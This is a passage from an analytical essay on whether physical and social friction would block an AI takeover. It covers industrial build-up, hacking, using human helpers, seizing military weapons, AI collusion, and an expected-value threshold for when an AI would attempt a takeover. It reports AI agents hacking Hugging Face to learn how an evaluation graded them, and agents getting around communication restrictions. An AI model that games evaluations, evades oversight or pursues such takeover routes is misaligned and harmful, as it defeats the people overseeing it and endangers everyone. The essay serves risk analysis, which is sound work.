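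How long an AI's industrial build-up takes depends mainly on how quickly its capacity can double. An AI whose machines start at a thousandth of world industrial output needs about ten doublings to catch up. That takes ten years if capacity doubles every year, or two and a half years if it doubles every three months. Kaveh's point about materials is a reason to expect slow doubling, because one scarce input can hold up the rest. Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, likewise urges people to think harder about what it takes to build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical swarm or shell of solar collectors around a star.

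Slow haulage supports the "by 2030" in Kaveh's title much better than the "probably ever". Kokotajlo and colleagues have said that when they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, and their median forecasts were somewhat later. A build-up that took thirty years would make their dates wrong, but it could end the same way. The "probably ever" claim depends on Kaveh's other point, that people would see the build-up coming, and on their being able to stop it.

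### Losing to an unseen move

Kaveh also objects to comparing the world with a chessboard, where we can be sure that the better player will win even if we don't know how. He writes that carrying this certainty over to the physical world is "fatally underestimating the friction of empirical reality". The comparison appears in If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, which uses the example of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Stockfish's opponents can predict that it will win, but not which moves it will make. MIRI adds that Stockfish changes its plan at once when an opponent obstructs it, and argues that any AI able to finish long, complicated tasks would need the same skill.

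The proponents are right that a sceptic can't demand the AI's exact moves. If every takeover story contains a flaw, that may only mean that the writers are less clever than the AI. MIRI's point is also a fair answer to Hotz, since an AI that could run a hardware company would already have learned to deal with wrong parts and late deliveries.

But we expect Stockfish to win when it starts from an equal position and every legal move succeeds without delay. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates from chess ratings that a grandmaster would reliably beat AlphaZero if AlphaZero started without its queen. This is a rough calculation, not a match result, and programs trained specifically to play without a queen have beaten strong players in fast games. Unlike a chess program, an AI might also start with few physical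 resources and acquire more.

Chess also shows that we can know some of a player's limits without matching their skill. A beginner who knows the rules can be certain that Stockfish can't give checkmate on its first move. Tests that must be run in sequence similarly set a minimum time for any plan that depends on them. A superintelligence might find a plan that avoids the sequence, so a sceptic has to show that every workable plan includes something slow. Kaveh shows this at most for plans that rebuild the world's industry.

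### The digital route

An AI can avoid most of these delays by attacking computers. Luuk grants that his argument is weakest there, because an attacker can try an idea and see the result almost at once. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not deliberately built a way into the network. In April, a model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time.

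The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching. The last condition matters most to the argument from friction, because a failed attempt lost the model only time, whereas defenders who noticed one could have cut off its access. Still, the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, and 95 such runs in a row would fit in the time Hotz's boat takes.

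Breaking into networks could give an AI information, money and more computing power. It might also let the AI take over existing equipment, including weapons, which would spare it much of the build-up that Kaveh finds implausible. But an AI can't replace a burnt-out transformer by getting into a power company's computers, and it would still need a factory to make chips from a stolen design. Even an AI that could break into any network would need people to do repairs and manufacturing until it had robots that could maintain themselves and the industry behind them.

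Forecasts of when AI could manage without people differ widely. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, because work in the physical world is expensive and keeps taking longer than people expect. If Lee is right, an AI that seized power soon would have to keep many people at work for decades.

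## Human cooperation, resistance and the comparison with armies

An AI that still needs human workers has to get people to do what it wants. In his essay in The New Atlantis, Elkus calls other people the greatest source of friction, and his examples include ride-hailing drivers who tricked pricing software and Americans who refused to wear masks. In both cases ordinary people frustrated organisations that had far more information. But the attempts to control them were clumsy, and a superintelligence might manage people better.

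### Resisting control and resisting clumsy control

Ride-hailing software raises fares when few drivers are available. Drivers who log off together can therefore create a shortage, wait for the fare to rise and log back on. The trick depends on a fixed rule, and software that detected the same drivers leaving and returning together could stop rewarding them. Elkus expects people to change their behaviour whenever a machine sets up a new system to control it. They probably would, but the machine can change its system too, so the advantage goes to whichever side adapts faster. The drivers also kept working for the companies and didn't threaten anyone's control of the business. An AI seeking power could tolerate a lot of cheating like that.

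To get people to wear masks, health officials needed most of the population to cooperate in public, every day and without pay. A secret plot needs far fewer people and can pay them, but they have to keep quiet. Suppose each helper who knows the truth has a 1% chance of exposing the plot in a given year. With ten such helpers, the plot has a 90% chance of staying secret for the year. With a hundred, the chance is 37%, and with a thousand it is close to zero. An AI could keep the number down by hiring people without telling them whom they work for or what the job is for, but they would then be bad at noticing when it had gone wrong.

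The mask campaign more closely resembles what an AI would face if it ruled openly and needed millions of people to obey. Neither example shows that people would refuse to work for an AI that paid them well and checked their work.

### Taking on the armed forces

Soldiers may be harder to manage than drivers. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that an AI could seize military power only by taking control of existing weapons, manufacturing its own, getting armed forces to stand down, or some combination of these. It could get them to stand down by threatening or persuading leaders into giving the order, provided their subordinates obeyed, or by controlling something so dangerous, such as a nuclear arsenal, that nobody dared fight back.

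Steckler, who once commanded a company in the US military, gives most detail on existing weapons. The United States has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Its military equipment is generally under guard, disconnected from the internet and useless without a crew. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's military drones make little difference, because humans pilot most of them and someone has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

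A guarded helicopter still needs fuel, spare parts and orders. An AI that controlled the networks delivering them could make the helicopter less useful over time without touching it. This would hamper the army but wouldn't give the AI an army of its own.

Steckler also doubts that the military will hand over control quickly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, decades after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. He expects people to become more alert to the risks of AI while such changes take place.

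He accepts that an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but argues that the worst scenarios are improbable by default because so many unlikely things would have to happen together. As in the earlier twenty-step calculation, the probability depends heavily on whether the events are independent. Suppose a takeover requires five conditions, each with a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. But a military that has handed its drones to an AI is more likely to hand over its logistics too, and an AI that can deceive one ministry can probably deceive another. If each condition after the first has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five is 0.3 × 0.8^4, or about 12%. Having several methods also helps the AI, as repeated attempts do, unless the same weakness makes them all fail.

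Poor odds might also deter an AI from attempting a takeover. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that classic arguments about AI risk assume an AI powerful enough to take over very easily, in many different ways. Without that assumption, the AI has to weigh an attempt against the alternatives. Suppose it values success at 100, peaceful coexistence at 40 and a failed attempt at 0. Then it should try only if its chance of success exceeds 40%. If it expects people to replace it soon, so that coexistence is worth only 5, the threshold falls to 5%. Friction that lowers the chance of success is therefore less likely to deter an AI that has little to lose.

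### Humans may remove the obstacles themselves

Most of the obstacles on Steckler's list are arrangements that people could change. He quotes a passage in which Ajeya Cotra describes AI agents coming to control an AI company and the development of later systems, when governments and militaries may fully depend on those systems. The army would then have put the AI in charge of the contents of a guarded hangar, so the AI would not have to break in.

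In *Could a company overpower nations*, Cotra explains why armies might rely on AI despite the danger. She expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already rely on AI to find and fix security flaws fast enough. She argues that every country's military would eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries.

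The Pentagon's plans give some support to both writers. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes under one headquarters. A memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth wants the command partly because technical and structural problems have held up the adoption of cheap drones, which is Steckler's complaint. Creating it also requires authorisation from Congress, and the department has been slow to modernise before, using floppy disks until 2019. But officials noted in the memo that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress didn't act, and a year is quick by the department's standards.

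Setting a deadline does not guarantee a working command, and humans may still pilot unmanned weapons. The plan is evidence that competition pushes armies to automate, but not that they will give general-purpose AI control of their weapons. But peacetime habits are a poor guide to what armies do when they feel threatened. The US Army still had mounted cavalry in the early 1940s, yet it crossed France in tanks and trucks in 1944.

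Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that an AI would not have to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. He assumes an AI that can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, and that takes far more computing to train than to run. If training takes 10^30 operations and running one copy for a year takes 3 × 10^21, for example, the computers that trained it could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate is several hundred million copies, over a hundred times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers. If a human-level AI took much less computing to train, the same calculation would give far fewer copies at the start.

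Having many copies wouldn't be enough to get an AI past Steckler's guards, since even 300 million programmers can't fly a helicopter that has no internet connection. Karnofsky answers that the copies would first need property where nobody could shut them down. They could recruit people to rent it by deceiving them, threatening them or honestly promising to treat them well after a takeover. The authorities might not recognise the danger, because the property would officially belong to humans. But he thinks people would more likely do most of the work for the AIs, by putting AI throughout the economy and perhaps in charge of robots and weapons, because doing so was profitable.

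Cotra and Karnofsky offer a better reply to Steckler than the claim that a superintelligence could overcome anything, because their argument depends on how much control people hand over to AI, which we can observe. A military that kept human crews, offline equipment and separate suppliers would still have much of the friction that Steckler relies on.

### An AI compared with an army

Danger and exhaustion, two of Clausewitz's main causes of friction, largely don't affect an AI. An AI that loses some of its computers may work more slowly but doesn't get discouraged, and the prospect of destruction doesn't necessarily deter it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the first anniversary of the book, describe AI agents at OpenAI that chose leaders and made sacrifices for their group. However, human helpers still get frightened and tired,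 so an AI that relies on them is still subject to friction from these causes.

Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, suggests that a conscious AI might have a kind of fear, valuing itself so highly that it regarded any human activity as a threat. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that a machine without human emotions would judge danger calmly. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, models badly misread their rivals under deadlines, whether or not they felt anything.

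Chance, deception and breakdown would still cause friction for an AI. Fog can block a drone's camera, opponents can lie, and chips can fail. Compagnoni grants that nonlinear dynamics, the source of chaos, rule out perfect knowledge, but still concludes that a superintelligence would suffer no friction compared with humans. That conclusion goes too far because better forecasts reduce only some friction. A broken satellite link, for example, delays an order no matter how intelligent the sender is.

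Compagnoni's main question is whether such an AI would change the nature of war, which Clausewitz described as a mixture of passion, chance and policy. Clausewitz thought human passion ruled out "war by algebra", in which the two sides settle a conflict by comparing their strengths. Compagnoni imagines two perfectly rational AI commanders who calculate how a battle would end and destroy their own resources accordingly. An AI might still have to fight humans, because they might not accept the calculation. Two AIs would first need a way to check each other's figures, because each would have reason to exaggerate its strength.

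Compagnoni also suggests that a conflict between humans and a superintelligence might not count as war, since people don't wage war on cats. The argument from friction can still hold, because Clausewitz illustrates friction with a delayed traveller who isn't at war.

An AI's advantage over an army could be greatest in coordination. Unlike the men of Clausewitz's battalion, copies of one AI can have the same training and aims. An army also has to give each recruit experience, while a developer can copy what one AI has learned to all the others. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), which is sceptical of the more alarming interpretations, reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite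 restrictions. But the agents Yudkowsky and his co-authors describe also argued with and pressured one another, so AIs working together don't automatically agree.

Similar minds may also make the same mistakes. Suppose three copies each get a question wrong 3% of the time and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.26% of the time. If they always make the same error, the majority is wrong 3% of the time, as often as a single copy. An opponent who finds a trick that fools one copy can also try it on the others, and it will probably work more reliably than the same lie told to several human officers.

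Current models are also less consistent than their best results suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When success required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. At 97% a step, a twenty-step plan with no second chances would succeed about 54% of the time.

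These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The top five models also succeeded at least once when given four tries, so they had the ability but didn't use it reliably. An AI that checked its own work could correct many such slips. Checking helps less when the AI has misread an image. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved perception much less than it improved work with text. Models from several companies also failed some of the same questions, so a second opinion from another company's model may not help. A superintelligence would presumably be more reliable, but no current result shows that its remaining errors would be independent.

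Lindsay sees judgement as a more basic difference between an AI and a commander. He divides military decisions into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can observe, automated weapons can act and AI can make predictions, but he thinks the judgement that guides the whole process, which includes goals, values and morals, remains a human job. He therefore expects automated warfare to depend more on people. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, adds that AI does well in business because it has plenty of data and chances to train, while war is rare, unpredictable and full of fog and friction.

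The shortage of data is a real problem for an AI planning an unprecedented takeover. The point about judgement is weaker, because a takeover does not require human values. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued their own aim well enough to break into another company, whether or not they cared about it in Lindsay's sense.

### Relative friction

An attacker can suffer a great deal of friction and still win. Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, concluded that the winning side in the 1991 Gulf War had about as much friction as the Germans did when they overran France and the Low Countries in May 1940. Both campaigns ended in quick victories. An attacker needs less friction than its opponent, and the difference is called relative friction. Watts hypothesizes that this advantage gives one side more options, leaves the other with fewer, or both.

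As one possible measure, he proposed the time each side takes to complete a decision cycle. Suppose an AI needs two days to find and repair a failure in its plan, while governments need three weeks to notice, agree on a response and carry it out. The AI can make ten repairs in that time. If governments can cut off its computers within a day, the AI can't finish even one repair.

The defenders in a takeover scenario would face plenty of friction too. The mask campaign shows this at least as well as it shows the AI's difficulties, because a public that ignores health officials may also ignore an order to stop using a popular AI. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts they would be enough. He compares the situation to civil wars, in which people can quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance of winning together.

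Elkus points out that defenders may have their own AI. Lindsay argues that new weapons usually meet new defences built with similar technology. A drone swarm might easily defeat a present-day infantry company, but by the time such swarms existed, the company would probably have changed too. He admits exceptions, such as the battle of Omdurman in 1898, where a British-led army with machine guns destroyed a much larger Sudanese force. Defences need time to develop, so Lindsay's argument is weaker if one AI gets far ahead quickly.

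The defenders' AI also has to stay on their side. Cotra warns that rival armies would probably train their systems in similar ways, and that the systems might cooperate against both governments even if their goals differed. Karnofsky likewise thinks a balance of power among AIs would be little protection if they were willing to work together against humans. But a plot between AIs would also face friction, because those with different goals would have reasons to betray each other and they would have to reach an agreement without their operators noticing.

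An AI might still face friction after winning the fight. Watts thought the most troubling friction in America's recent wars came after the major combat, when the United States tried to achieve its political aims. More than a year after the main fighting in Iraq, he still could not tell how far the United States would succeed there. An AI that only wanted humans out of the way would avoid this problem, but one that needed them to run power stations and chip factories would depend on workers who could slow down, falsify reports or strike.
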